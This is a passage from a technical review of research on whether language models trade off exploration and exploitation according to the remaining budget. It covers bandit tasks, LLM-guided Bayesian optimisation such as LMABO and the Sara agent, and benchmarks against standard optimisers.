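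Loya, Sinha and Futrell (2023), in *Exploring the Sensitivity of LLMs' Decision-Making Capabilities*, tested three OpenAI models, varying both the temperature (three values) and the prompt. Some prompts let the model reason step by step before choosing. They report that simple changes to the prompt produce a human-like trade-off between exploration and exploitation. They base this on regret, which fell over the six free choices, as it does in people.

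Falling regret is weak evidence that a model uses the horizon, because a player who ignores the horizon also improves as payouts accumulate. The team also compared prompts at the temperature where each model's regret fell most steeply. The experiment does show that prompt wording strongly affects these models. GPT-3.5 did worse than random choice when told to choose the machine it had seen less often, and better than people when told to compare average payouts. Neither result shows whether the model would explore more when told that more rounds remain.

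*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) applied the original comparison to 35 models. It defined directed exploration as the effect of the horizon on choosing the less familiar machine. Of the seven well-known models it examined more closely, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, all but Google's text-bison earned more than people did, but almost all lacked human-like exploration. The exception was the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 70B, which showed more random exploration than people. Its choices became noisier when more rounds remained, so at least one model of that generation seems to have responded to the horizon, though only through random exploration, the cruder of the two kinds.

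Coda-Forno and colleagues also set the temperature to zero and made the models answer immediately. They tried step-by-step reasoning only on other tasks in their benchmark. Both clean comparisons of horizons therefore tested models that had to choose without reasoning first. The study that allowed reasoning reported a measure that doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon.

### A model trained on human choices

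A model might learn the horizon effect from training on the choices of people who show it. Centaur (unrelated to the optimiser of the same name) is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that Binz and colleagues trained further on human choices from 160 psychology experiments, including the horizon task.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found that Centaur could predict a real participant's next choice from their earlier ones about as well as a model that psychologists had designed for this kind of learning. They also had Centaur play the game itself, adding its own choices and their payouts to the prompt. Its play did not show the effect of the horizon, and its share of good choices did not rise over the game as it does in people.

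The two results are compatible. A rule that always predicts "the same as last time" is right about most of a person's choices, because people often repeat themselves, but a player who followed it would never switch. Centaur may also have relied on the participant's earlier choices for its predictions. Namazova and colleagues measured how often the model chose the machine with the higher true average, which is a coarser measure than how often it chose the less familiar machine on the first free choice. Even so, training Centaur on people's choices in this task was not enough to make it behave as they do.

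### Poor exploration at a fixed horizon

Most bandit studies of language models test whether a model explores enough to find the best arm, but don't compare its exploration across different horizons. A model might respond to the horizon and still explore badly, for example by exploring too little with 100 choices left and even less with 10. It is also possible to explore well while ignoring the horizon, as the upper confidence bound algorithm does in bandits.

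*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known of these studies. In the main experiment, a model chose one of five buttons in each of 100 rounds. The best button gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and each of the others did so with probability 0.4. The prompt stated the total number of rounds. The team combined five yes-or-no features of the prompt into 32 designs and tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

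The only combination that worked well was GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted that it should balance exploration and exploitation, listed the average payout of every button, and asked for step-by-step reasoning. In five of ten runs with the most basic prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the last 50 rounds. The upper confidence bound failed this way in 2 per cent of runs, and a greedy program, which always picks the button with the best average so far, did so in 48 per cent. With some other prompts, GPT-4 failed in the opposite way and kept pressing all the buttons about equally often.

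The problem was visible in total reward only over longer runs. Over 100 rounds, GPT-4's median reward with the basic prompt was higher than the upper confidence bound algorithm's, because in some runs GPT-4 happened to settle on the best button early. Over 500 rounds, GPT-4 hardly used the best button in more than 60 per cent of runs, and its reward fell well below the algorithm's.

The 500-round experiment was run to check that the failures persist, so we can't use it to determine whether GPT-4 explored more in the opening rounds when the prompt described a longer game. A smaller experiment in the same paper shows that such a comparison needs a fixed history, because the same algorithm can appear to explore more or less depending on the earlier rounds. Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave several algorithms 30-round records from different players and had each algorithm make the next choice.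 The upper confidence bound algorithm picked the button with the fewest presses in 46 per cent of cases when the record came from random play, but in 9 per cent when the record came from its own play.

Agents in recent work still commit early to one option. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents repeatedly chose which of two other agents should do a task. In 30 runs of 50 rounds each, they typically settled on one partner within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs it was the worse one. Because all runs had the same length, this result is again about how well agents explore, not whether they explore more when more rounds remain.

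### Exploring and exploiting as separate skills

A model may also appear to explore badly because it can't tell which arm looks best. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, therefore tested exploration and exploitation separately.

To test exploitation, Harris and Slivkins gave a model a finished record of payouts from five arms and asked which arm had the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often got this wrong, especially when the record was long or the averages were close. GPT-5-mini was right every time. Harris and Slivkins think the older models' errors partly explain the earlier failures, in which the models had to work from a raw list of results. The one success in 2024 fits this explanation, because the prompt supplied the averages.

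The newer models did less well when the best arm depended on the situation. In one set of puzzles, the model read a description of a room and chose an action whose value depended on what was in the room. Linear regression chose correctly about 70 per cent of the time, even though the true relationship wasn't linear. Every language model tested did worse, including GPT-5.2.

To test exploration, Harris and Slivkins asked a model to pick a few promising options from a very large set. An ordinary bandit algorithm then ran for 1,000 rounds to find the best of them. In one task, the options were 1,682 films and the rewards came from a real user's ratings. With ten films picked by the small open model Mistral-7B, the algorithm collected a total reward of about 735, compared with 570 for ten random films. With 19 films, the total was 675 for the model's picks and 617 for one random film from each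 of 19 genres. The model's knowledge of films evidently helped it choose which ones the algorithm should try.

Neither half of the study varies the horizon, the number of choices remaining. In the exploitation puzzles, the number of rounds is the length of the past record, and in the exploration tasks the bandit algorithm, not the language model, decides how to use the 1,000 rounds. GPT-5-mini's perfect score would still help interpret a future test that varies the horizon. If such a model passed over the machine with the higher average so far when six choices remained, an error in averaging would be an unlikely explanation.

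*Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) separates exploration from exploitation within a single run. It estimates how much reward a perfect exploiter could have earned from what the model had discovered, so the missing reward can be divided into a part due to poor exploration and a part due to poor exploitation.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, identify both kinds of error from an agent's actions alone. Their agents move around a grid map that they can see only in part, and have to find and complete subtasks in the right order to reach a goal. The state of the map determines what a sensible agent could be doing:

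- If no subtask is ready to complete, the agent has to explore.
- If the goal is ready, or if another subtask is ready and no reachable cells remain unvisited, the agent has to exploit what it knows.
- If a subtask other than the goal is ready and there are still unvisited cells, the agent may do either.

A step counts as an error if it brings the agent no closer to any useful cell or if the agent keeps circling through cells it has already visited.

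Across 13 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, exploration error accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in success rates, and exploitation error for less than 1 per cent. Park and colleagues note that this partly reflects the task, since an agent can't complete subtasks it hasn't found. GPT-4.1 reached the goal in 63 per cent of episodes without advice, in 80 per cent when one added sentence told it to prioritise exploration, and in 50 per cent when the sentence favoured exploitation. Giving it an organised record of the map and the subtasks raised its success rate from 63 to 93 per cent, so here too some of what looks like poor exploration seems to be poor record-keeping.

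The rule for spotting errors does not use the number of steps left, so it would not count an error if an agent with three steps to go walked into unknown territory while a ready subtask lay next to it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached the goal every time, but Claude spent a smaller share of its steps purely on exploring in the second half of an episode. This could be a response to the shrinking budget or to knowing more of the map by then, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

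### Reasoning models

The clean horizon comparisons of 2022 and 2024 used long-outdated models, and there appears to be no published run of the horizon task on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. These models reason at length before answering, so they can consider what a new payout would be worth over six rounds, which GPT-3 could not do. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) tests OpenAI's o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 in ordinary bandits, and reports how often each model picks the arm with the best average so far and how much regret it accumulates. Neither measure on its own shows whether a model's choices depend on the number of rounds left.

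The closest substitute is *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), which told models their budget and varied it. One of its three tasks is a search through a tree of 772 points with hidden values. From the start, the model can enter branches whose values are high early but then hardly improve, or branches whose values start low and rise steadily. It can query only points next to those it has already seen, and only the best value found by the end counts. The table shows the average result as a share of the highest possible value. The simple program in the last row picks its next point at random, favouring points that follow a high value.

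| | 36 queries | 48 queries | 60 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium reasoning | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5-nano, medium reasoning | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Simple program | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

JafariRaviz and colleagues conclude from all three tasks that the models make poor use of extra budget. In the tree search, the models gain more than the program between 36 and 60 queries, but the program has almost nothing left to gain. The models' gain also doesn't show that they use the stated number of queries. A model that ignored this number would still find better values with 60 queries because it would get further along its branch.

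The team then divided the 48 queries among four separate runs of 12 and kept the best result. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.94. A single run of 48 could have made all the same queries, so GPT-5 must have used its longer run badly. (On a logic puzzle with hidden rules, the same division changed its score from 0.78 to 0.76.) The gain is strong evidence that a recent model, at least with minimal reasoning, commits too early. The comparison can't show whether GPT-5 failed to adjust to the larger budget or adjusted but still explored too little, because it uses final scores rather than choices from the same partly explored tree.

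## Telling a language model how many evaluations are left in an optimisation run

Ngo, Phan-Trong and colleagues (2026) describe LMABO in *Adaptive Acquisition Selection for Bayesian Optimization with Large Language Models*. In this method, a language model reads how many trials are left and picks the acquisition function that will choose the next trial. They froze runs of Bayesian optimisation and changed only the stated number of trials left. They also measured how much worse the method performs when the prompt omits that number.

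### One trial with LMABO

A run begins with a small set of evaluated points. For each further trial, LMABO goes through the same steps:

1. A program fits a Gaussian process to the results so far.
2. The program writes a short summary of the run. It gives the number of points evaluated, the number of iterations left, the number of input variables, the best result and the range of results, the distance from the last point to its nearest neighbour, and the surrogate's fitted settings, which describe how quickly the function seems to vary.
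3. The language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in the main experiments, replies with the name of one acquisition function and a brief justification.
4. The program finds the point that scores highest on that function, evaluates it, and adds the result to the data.

The model can choose among 12 functions, five of which Ngo and colleagues class as exploitative. The *posterior mean* picks the point with the best prediction and ignores uncertainty. *Probability of improvement* (PI) picks the point most likely to beat the best result so far by any margin. The other three are expected improvement (EI) and the logarithms of PI and EI. Taking a logarithm doesn't change which point scores highest, but log EI is easier for a computer to maximise than EI when the values are tiny.

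The other seven are exploratory. They include the upper confidence bound (UCB), the knowledge gradient, and the surrogate's uncertainty on its own. *Thompson sampling* draws one random function that fits the data and picks that function's best point. Three kinds of *entropy search* pick the trial that should reveal the most about where the best point lies, how good it is, or both.

The model never receives the candidate points or the predictions for them, so it can't weigh a particular promising point against a particular uncertain one. It can respond to the budget only by choosing a general balance between exploration and exploitation for the next trial.

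In preliminary experiments, the model sometimes ignored details it was given, such as the number of remaining iterations, so the team added a reminder to consider all the information.

### The score with and without the remaining budget

The main experiment covers 50 problems: 30 mathematical test functions and 20 machine-learning tuning tasks. Ngo and colleagues ran every method ten times on each problem, with 50 trials per run, or 100 for problems with ten or more input variables. After each trial, they recorded the gap between the best result so far and the best known value, then added up these gaps over the run. They divided each method's total by the best method's total on that problem, so a score of 1 is the best possible and 1.21 means a total 21 per cent above the best. They also ranked 38 methods, including the variants of LMABO, on each problem.

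| Method | Average score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| LMABO | 1.21 | 5.62 |
| EI throughout | 1.34 | 13.08 |
| LMABO without the remaining budget | 1.40 | 15.72 |
| A random choice among the 12 functions | 1.43 | 17.36 |
| LMABO without the distance to the nearest point | 1.50 | 19.76 |
| LMABO without the surrogate's settings | 1.50 | 20.04 |
| Thompson sampling first, then EI | 1.86 | 24.06 |
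| LMABO without the advice to avoid functions that failed | 1.92 | 28.30 |
| Thompson sampling throughout | 2.07 | 25.46 |

Of the three pieces of information the team removed, the remaining budget matters least. Without it, though, the language model does worse than constant EI instead of better, and the loss is too consistent across the 50 problems to be chance.

It is harder to tell how the model used the number. The score counts the remaining gap after every trial, so earlier improvements affect it more. In a run of 50 trials, an improvement on the first trial lowers all 50 gaps, while the same improvement on the last trial lowers only one. Better final trials can therefore explain very little of the difference between 1.21 and 1.40. Most of it must come from earlier choices, where the right response to the budget is less obvious.

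The ablated prompt probably still contained some clues about the budget. The paper prints only the full prompt, which has a separate line for the number of points evaluated so far. If the ablation removed only the line with the remaining iterations, the model could still see how many trials it had made. The opening instructions also mention remaining iterations twice, in the list of fields and as something the justification might refer to. But no other line gives the total. The experiment therefore seems to compare a model that knows only how many trials it has made with one that also knows how many remain. That is the right comparison for budget awareness, since the theoretical weight in UCB also depends only on past trials.

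The experiment lacks a neutral control, though, such as replacing the remaining budget with an irrelevant number. Without the distance to the nearest point, or without the surrogate's settings, LMABO scores worse than a random choice among the 12 functions. It would be odd for a model with most of the relevant information to choose worse than chance just because one item was missing. Perhaps the opening instructions still described the missing field, and this mismatch did harm. Nabi and colleagues' experiment with a neutral sentence showed how easily such side effects can be mistaken for an effect of budget information.

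### Changing only the stated number

The frozen prompts provide more direct evidence. Ngo and colleagues took one prompt from each of three runs on different problems, at the fifth, 25th and 45th trials. They changed one field at a time and recorded which function the model chose. The table shows the model's choices for different stated numbers of trials left, with exploratory functions in italics.

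| Early prompt (true number 46) | Middle prompt (true number 26) | Late prompt (true number 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1: posterior mean | 1: PI | 1: EI |
| 10: log EI | 5: log EI | 5: *knowledge gradient* |
| 40: *entropy search* | 20: *knowledge gradient* | 6: *entropy search* |
| 46: log EI | 26: *Thompson sampling* | 10: *entropy search* |
| 50: *entropy search* | 30: *Thompson sampling* | 50: *entropy search* |
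| 100: *entropy search* | 100: log PI | 100: *entropy search* |

The model always chose an exploitative function with one trial left, and it chose an exploratory one with 100 left in two of the three cases. In the middle prompt, it chose PI for one of these budgets and log PI for the other. Both functions rank the candidates identically, so the model effectively applied the same rule with 1 trial left as with 100.

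Some of the unevenness has nothing to do with the budget, because small changes in a number can evidently change which method the model chooses. In the early prompt, the model switched from log EI to entropy search when the stated budget changed from 46 to 40 or 50. It made the same switch when the team changed the standard deviation of past results from about 63 to 60 or 70, which should hardly matter.

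The choices with one trial left stand out from this noise. In the early prompt, no other change made the model choose the posterior mean. In the middle and late prompts, it switched away from exploration only when the team changed the best result or one of the two trial counts. The experiment therefore shows that changing only the stated remaining budget can change a language model's choice, and that an extremely small budget shifts the choice towards exploitation.

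But the experiment was small, with one prompt per stage and one older model. The altered numbers also contradicted the rest of the conversation. The early prompt, for instance, gave one trial remaining right after a countdown in the high forties.

### One trial left

If measurements are noise-free and only the best observed result counts, EI is the best rule for the last trial. The model chose EI only in the late prompt. It chose the posterior mean in the early prompt and PI in the middle one. These rules can pick different points. In the earlier example, EI picks the more uncertain candidate B, while the posterior mean and PI pick A, whose expected improvement is about a fifth smaller than B's.

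The model showed the same preference in the full experiment, using the posterior mean heavily near the end of its runs. It seems to follow the rule of thumb that one should exploit at the end, which is too strong when only the best result counts. The mistake matters little in this study because the last trial hardly affects the score. In one example run that the paper prints in detail, however, the model chose EI with one trial left, correctly explaining that EI targets the expected gain over the best observed value.

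Its reasons are not always so reliable. For the unaltered early prompt, the model's stated reasons for choosing log EI included that many iterations remained, which called for a strong element of exploration, and that EI had recently failed to improve the result. Favouring exploration was a sensible conclusion to draw from the budget, but log EI and EI pick the same point, so choosing log EI added no exploration.

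### Would a fixed schedule do as well?

Ngo and colleagues tested a schedule that explores first and exploits later without a language model, using Thompson sampling and then EI. It scored 1.86, much worse than the 1.34 for EI throughout, so this schedule can't explain LMABO's advantage, though another explore-then-exploit schedule might.

The schedule was a weak baseline, however. Thompson sampling scored badly on its own, perhaps because the team maximised it only over a random set of candidates but searched most of the other acquisition functions more thoroughly. The scoring also penalises any schedule that starts slowly. A few very bad results also raised the schedule's average; it scored 1.63 or better on three quarters of the problems.

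Instead, LMABO often used entropy search in the first few trials, relied mostly on EI, log EI and Thompson sampling, and turned to the posterior mean near the end. No baseline uses that sequence, so a well-chosen schedule might do as well as the model.

Increasing use of the posterior mean as the budget runs out is, on its own, weak evidence of budget awareness. Another baseline, No-PASt-BO, showed the same pattern, although it picks acquisition functions by their past success and has no access to the remaining budget.

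Much of LMABO's performance also depends on an instruction unrelated to the budget, which advises the model to avoid acquisition functions that have failed to improve the result. Without it, the model kept choosing ineffective functions, and its score fell to 1.92. LMABO switched between exploratory and exploitative functions far more often than established methods for combining acquisition functions, and it tended to return to exploration when progress stopped. A short program that switched in the same way would have been an informative baseline.

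The most important missing baseline is a method that plans over several remaining trials. The knowledge gradient, the nearest thing in the comparison, looks only one step ahead, and it scored 1.66. The study therefore can't show whether the model uses the remaining budget as well as a planner would. LMABO is at least fast, at about nine seconds per trial including the surrogate, whereas the four-step planner of Astudillo and colleagues took minutes. (The two teams used different problems and computers.)

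In one version of *LLINBO* (Chang, Azvar and colleagues, 2025), a weighted coin toss before each trial determines whether a language model or a Gaussian process picks the next point. The probability of using the Gaussian process rises towards 1 on a schedule that the user sets in advance, because Chang and colleagues expect the language model's general knowledge to help most when data are scarce. A user who needs to limit calls to the language model can choose a schedule that keeps the expected number within that limit, without the language model having to reason about any budget.

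### Sara, an agent that can evaluate, compute or stop

LMABO leaves the language model one decision per trial. Brunzema and colleagues leave it almost all of them. Their agent, Sara, is a general-purpose language model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, that operates a Bayesian optimisation program called lenz by typing commands. At each step, Sara can take one of three kinds of action:

- It can *evaluate* a point, which uses up one trial.
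- It can *compute*, for example by asking lenz for a prediction or a proposed point, or by narrowing the search region. This uses tokens and computing time but no trials.
- It can *stop* and return the best result so far.

The paper formally describes what Sara observes in four parts: the results so far, the current settings of lenz, the task description with any later instructions, and the record of the conversation and commands. The remaining budget is not a separate item, so Sara has to track it by subtracting the number of trials in the log from the total, if the task description gives one. The lenz program can report how many trials it has recorded, but its set-up command has no field for a limit, and none of its acquisition functions accounts for the number of trials remaining.

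Sara's standing instructions treat the budget mainly as a matter of when to stop. Sara should establish the total budget before starting, spend all of it by default, and report at the end how much it used and how much was left. It may stop early only if it has reached the target, the surrogate has converged, no permissible point remains, or lenz keeps proposing points it has already tried. A lack of recent progress is not a reason to stop. The instructions list several things to consider when choosing the next move, namely how far to trust the surrogate, what Sara knows beforehand and what the last result changed, but the list doesn't include how many trials are left.

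Even with these instructions, Opus 4.8 tends to stop earlier than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The experiments cap the number of trials but don't penalise each one, so leaving trials unused brings no benefit. Sara's median final result was better with GPT-5.5 than with Opus 4.8 on 11 of the 12 problems for which the paper lists final results. Opus 4.8's earlier stopping may have contributed to this, but GPT-5.5 also consulted lenz more often and used 1.5 to 2 times as many tokens, and the study doesn't separate these effects.

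Brunzema and colleagues also tracked which commands Sara used during a run. On a simulated chemical reaction with a budget of 40 trials, Sara began with general requests for a proposed point, then asked for points within a chosen region, and later asked for points close to the best one so far. Near the end, it checked the best result and the state of the study more often. Sara appears to have adapted its commands to the shrinking budget.

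However, the timing of the change depended on what Sara was told about the reaction. It soon moved on from general requests when given a description of the chemistry, but otherwise kept making them for much longer and turned to local refinement more gradually. The budget was 40 trials in both cases, so the number left can't explain the difference in timing. The late checks are also ambiguous, because an agent that has decided to stop for any reason would naturally look up its best result first.

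A variant of Sara without access to the surrogate also switched behaviour for a reason other than the shrinking budget. On standard test functions, it first spread its trials out, then suddenly began to improve much faster. In the logs, the change came at roughly the point where the model recognised the function from its results, even though the team had renamed the variables and moved the optimum. It identified the ten-variable Ackley function in all ten runs and the six-variable Hartmann function in four of ten. Someone who saw only the model's choices could easily have mistaken the switch for a response to the budget.

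Sara sometimes saves turns at the expense of trials. Its instructions are to reason about each result before choosing the next trial, but models trained as coding agents still tend to request several points at once or run trials in a loop. Brunzema and colleagues attribute this to a habit of keeping the number of turns low. Fewer turns save some of the internal budget, but Sara then chooses trials without using the latest results, and trials are the scarce resource in the task. Changing the prompt reduced this habit but didn't eliminate it.

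Without a description of the problem, Sara performs about as well as Ax, an established Bayesian optimisation program, and improves at about the same rate. With a description, Sara often does better, so the gains seem to come from background knowledge. On the simulated reaction above, its median final yield with a description was 0.3 percentage points below the optimum, compared with 7.4 for Ax. None of the study's comparisons varies only the stated budget, so the results can't show whether Sara uses the number of trials left.

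The paper's appendix sketches an objective that would make stopping a real trade-off. In simplified form, the agent would maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,U-\lambda_{\text{eval}}\,C_{\text{eval}}-\lambda_{\text{comp}}\,C_{\text{comp}}\,\big]$$

within any hard limit on trials, time or money. $U$ is the value of the final solution, $C_{\text{eval}}$ is the total cost of the trials, and $C_{\text{comp}}$ is the total cost of the computation between them. The two weights $\lambda$ set how much each cost counts. Brunzema and colleagues propose this as a possible goal for training and did not train a model on it.

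### Exploration weights over a run

Almasi and colleagues have a language model state its balance between exploration and exploitation before each trial. One call to the model, the *strategy agent*, divides a total weight of 1 among four aims. Exploitation means staying close to the best known parameters, informativeness means visiting unexplored regions, diversity means spreading the trials out, and representativeness means learning how the parameters relate to the results. A second call, the *generation agent*, receives these weights and proposes the next parameters.

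On the Rosenbrock function, a smooth test problem with a long, curved valley, the strategy agent favoured exploitation at first and then shifted weight towards exploration. Almasi and colleagues think the model misclassified slow but steady progress along the valley as stagnation. EI and UCB kept following the valley and did better. The model favoured exploitation throughout when it tuned a machine-learning system and when it controlled a robot that pushes objects, though it also explored a moderate amount in the robot task.

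The weights did not follow the pattern of exploring first and exploiting later in any of the three tasks. The sample prompts don't give the number of evaluations left, so this result isn't evidence that the model would ignore that number. An experimenter could freeze a run of this design and compare the weights under two stated budgets. They would also have to check the proposed parameters, because stated intentions to explore revealed little about the chosen experiments in Akke and colleagues' study.

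*VRL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, includes a method called VEX² that gives a language model the history of failed attempts at a task and the number of attempts left. The model lists strategies for the whole task, including known ones to exploit and alternatives to explore, and divides the remaining attempts among them. It is asked to make the shares add up to the number left. After every failure, the model makes a new plan for the attempts that remain. The division is only advisory, but it records the intended use of each remaining attempt, so an experimenter could compare a plan for eight attempts with a plan for two.

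## Language models against standard optimisers at equal budgets

In many comparisons of language models with Bayesian optimisation, every method starts with the same data and gets the same number of further trials.

Comparing a language model with a standard optimiser at equal budgets shows which finds better solutions, but not whether the language model considers how many trials remain. A model may win because it learned in training which settings usually work, and it would make the same first guess with 5 trials left as with 500. It may also lose because it is bad at numerical search, even if it changes its strategy sensibly as the trials run out. None of the standard optimisers in the studies below takes account of the number of trials left.

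Four studies use this design or something close to it. *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticBBO-Bench, which covers 77 tasks in five domains. ("BBO" stands for black-box optimisation, the kind of search Bayesian optimisation was designed for.) *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (Redko, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) compares models with a standard optimiser on mathematical functions without any description. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026), the task is to improve the training of a small language model. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives agents five attempts to improve each of 30 machine-learning experiments from public research code.

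| Study | Trials after the start | Remaining budget in the prompt | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 25 to 200 | Yes, every round (agents) | Mostly the best result so far, averaged over the run |
| Redko and colleagues | 50, in some tests 75 or 100 | No, only the number of the current trial | Best result by the end |
| Ferreira and colleagues | As many as fit into 24 hours, often about 300 | No | Best result by the end |
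| Huai and colleagues | 5 | Yes, though sometimes in training epochs | Result of the last run |

None of the four papers varies the stated budget while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. The budgets are also equal only in trials or training time. The tokens a language model uses to choose a trial don't count, although Ferreira and colleagues cap the length of each answer.

### A score that favours early gains

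Chen and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in two ways. With direct prompting, the model reads the task and the past results and names the next candidate. As an agent, it can also write and run Python code before it submits a candidate, for instance to fit its own model to the results.

Two of the baselines are forms of Bayesian optimisation. GP-BO fits a Gaussian process and picks the point with the highest log expected improvement. TuRBO uses Thompson sampling inside a region around the best point, and expands the region after successes and shrinks it after failures.

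| | Mathematical functions | Machine-learning settings | Database settings | Chip layout | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with code | 0.661 | 0.554 | 0.525 | 0.544 | 0.840 |
| Direct prompting | 0.460 | 0.519 | 0.388 | 0.465 | 0.565 |
| TuRBO | 0.592 | 0.387 | 0.660 | 0.438 | – |
| GP-BO | 0.497 | 0.432 | 0.531 | 0.527 | – |

The agent came first in every domain except database tuning, where TuRBO won clearly. In molecular design, no method without a language model scored above 0.127. In tuning machine-learning settings, where each method had only 25 new trials, even direct prompting beat GP-BO and TuRBO. A language model's training data probably includes a great deal about what works in these areas.

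The score for a run with $B$ new trials is

$$S=0.7\cdot\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}q_j+0.3\,q_B$$

where $q_j$ is the quality of the best result after trial $j$. Quality is 0 for the best of the starting points and, on most tasks, 0.6 for the level that GP-BO reaches by the end.

Because 70 per cent of the score is an average over the whole run, it favours early gains over longer exploration, as does the score in the LMABO study. Suppose one method reaches a quality of 0.6 on the first of 100 trials and never improves, so it scores 0.6. Another method stays at 0 for 50 trials while it explores, then reaches 0.8. It finds the better solution but scores only 0.52, and it would have to reach about 0.92 to match the first method's score.

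Every round's prompt gives the number of trials made and the number remaining, so the agent doesn't have to track its budget. The paper doesn't print the prompt for direct prompting, which may not have included these numbers. Some of the agent's advantage over direct prompting could therefore come from budget information, though its ability to run code is much more likely to explain it.

Chen and colleagues also compared seven models as agents on one task from each domain. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.591 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 0.584, but each model ran only once per task, so this difference means little. The molecular task strongly affects these averages. Six of the seven models scored above 0.8 on it, while the Gaussian-process baseline scored 0.343. Over the other four tasks, the baseline averaged 0.530, and only GPT-6 Astra did better, with 0.579.

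### Greedy search on unfamiliar functions

Redko and colleagues removed as much task knowledge as they could, giving their models only the permitted range of each input and the list of past trials. They mainly compared the models with CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which draws its trials from a bell-shaped distribution. As results come in, CMA-ES moves the distribution's centre towards the better points, adjusts its overall width (the step size), and updates a matrix that sets its shape, stretching it in directions that have worked. CMA-ES usually searches more locally late in a run, but it does so in response to its results rather than to the number of trials left.

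Whether the language models beat a standard optimiser depended on the type of function. With 50 trials, three models (gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) beat CMA-ES on an average of 82 out of 100 functions built from random formulas. These functions were relatively easy because the goal was to minimise the absolute value of a formula, and a formula that changes sign reaches the minimum of zero along a whole curve. The models beat CMA-ES on only 40 of 100 problems that involved fitting two parameters to a physical system such as a pendulum, and on 13 of 48 standard test functions with five inputs.

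The models searched greedily, moving mostly in one direction from wherever they had found a good result. On the physics problems, the straight line from their first trial to their last was 68 per cent as long as the path they took, compared with 17 per cent for CMA-ES. On average, they found their best point at trial 46 of 50, compared with trial 35 for CMA-ES, so they were evidently still improving, but slowly.

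To examine individual choices, Redko and colleagues evaluated ten random points on a smooth, bowl-shaped function and asked each model for five more. All three models stayed close to the best point, even when the prompt told them to imitate Bayesian optimisation. Staying close is a good strategy on such a simple function, so this test is better evidence that the instruction had little effect than that the models judged badly. The results on the physics problems are stronger evidence that staying close to the best point is harmful.

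The team then extended the runs on the five-input functions from 50 trials to 75 and 100. To measure *coverage*, they centred a ball on the average of all the points tried, made it just large enough to reach the farthest one, and divided its volume by that of the search space.

| | 50 trials | 75 trials | 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, coverage | 11.76% | 15.21% | 17.12% |
| gpt-oss-120b, wins against CMA-ES out of 48 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
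| DeepSeek-V3.2, coverage | 17.31% | 19.31% | 25.78% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, wins against CMA-ES out of 48 | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| CMA-ES, coverage | 41.08% | 58.12% | 66.21% |

Both models fell further behind the standard optimisers when all methods had more trials. However, coverage exaggerates the difference in how widely the methods searched. With five inputs, volume grows with the fifth power of the radius, so a ball with 3.9 times the volume (66.21 against 17.12 per cent) is only about 31 per cent wider. A single distant point can also raise coverage a lot.

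The prompts give only the number of the current trial, never the total or the number left. At trial 10, a model gets the same kind of prompt whether the run will end after 50 trials or 100, so it could not plan for the longer run. The table therefore can't show whether language models would adapt to a larger budget if they were told about it. It does show that these models search poorly and that extra trials don't fix this, as the bandit experiments also suggested.

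Making the models explore more wasn't enough to improve them. In one variant, a tree-search program made the model branch out from many earlier points. Coverage on the physics problems averaged 96 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for the plain models, but the plain models still won 54 of the 100 comparisons. The extra exploration left fewer trials for refining good points. Redko and colleagues attribute this partly to their own choice of settings.

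### Training a small language model

In Andrej Karpathy's program *autoresearch*, a language model repeatedly edits the code that trains a much smaller one. Ferreira and colleagues used it to compare nine methods. Each training run lasted five minutes, and each method had 24 hours of training time, with three repetitions. The score is the small model's bits per byte, which measures how well it predicts text, and lower is better. The original code scores about 0.991.

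Some methods could edit the code freely, while the others only chose values for 14 settings, such as network depth and learning rates. TPE (tree-structured Parzen estimator) was in the second group. It is a relative of GP-BO that models where good and bad settings lie instead of predicting each result. The step in the table is the average distance between consecutive trials.

| Method | Best result (lower is better) | Runs that ran out of memory | Step |
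|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% | 0.499 |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 | 15% | 0.341 |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% | 0.413 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 editing code | 0.9770 | 5% | – |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% | 0.580 |
| Qwen3.5-27B editing code | 0.9814 | 12% | – |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% | 1.382 |
| Qwen3.5-27B choosing 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% | 0.057 |

The last row shows the most extreme case of greedy search. In about 289 trials, Qwen, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, made steps a seventh as long as TPE's, hardly improved on the original code, and did worse than random search. Opus 4.6 did much better when it could edit the code. It ranks behind TPE in the paper, but by only 0.0002, far less than the variation between repetitions.

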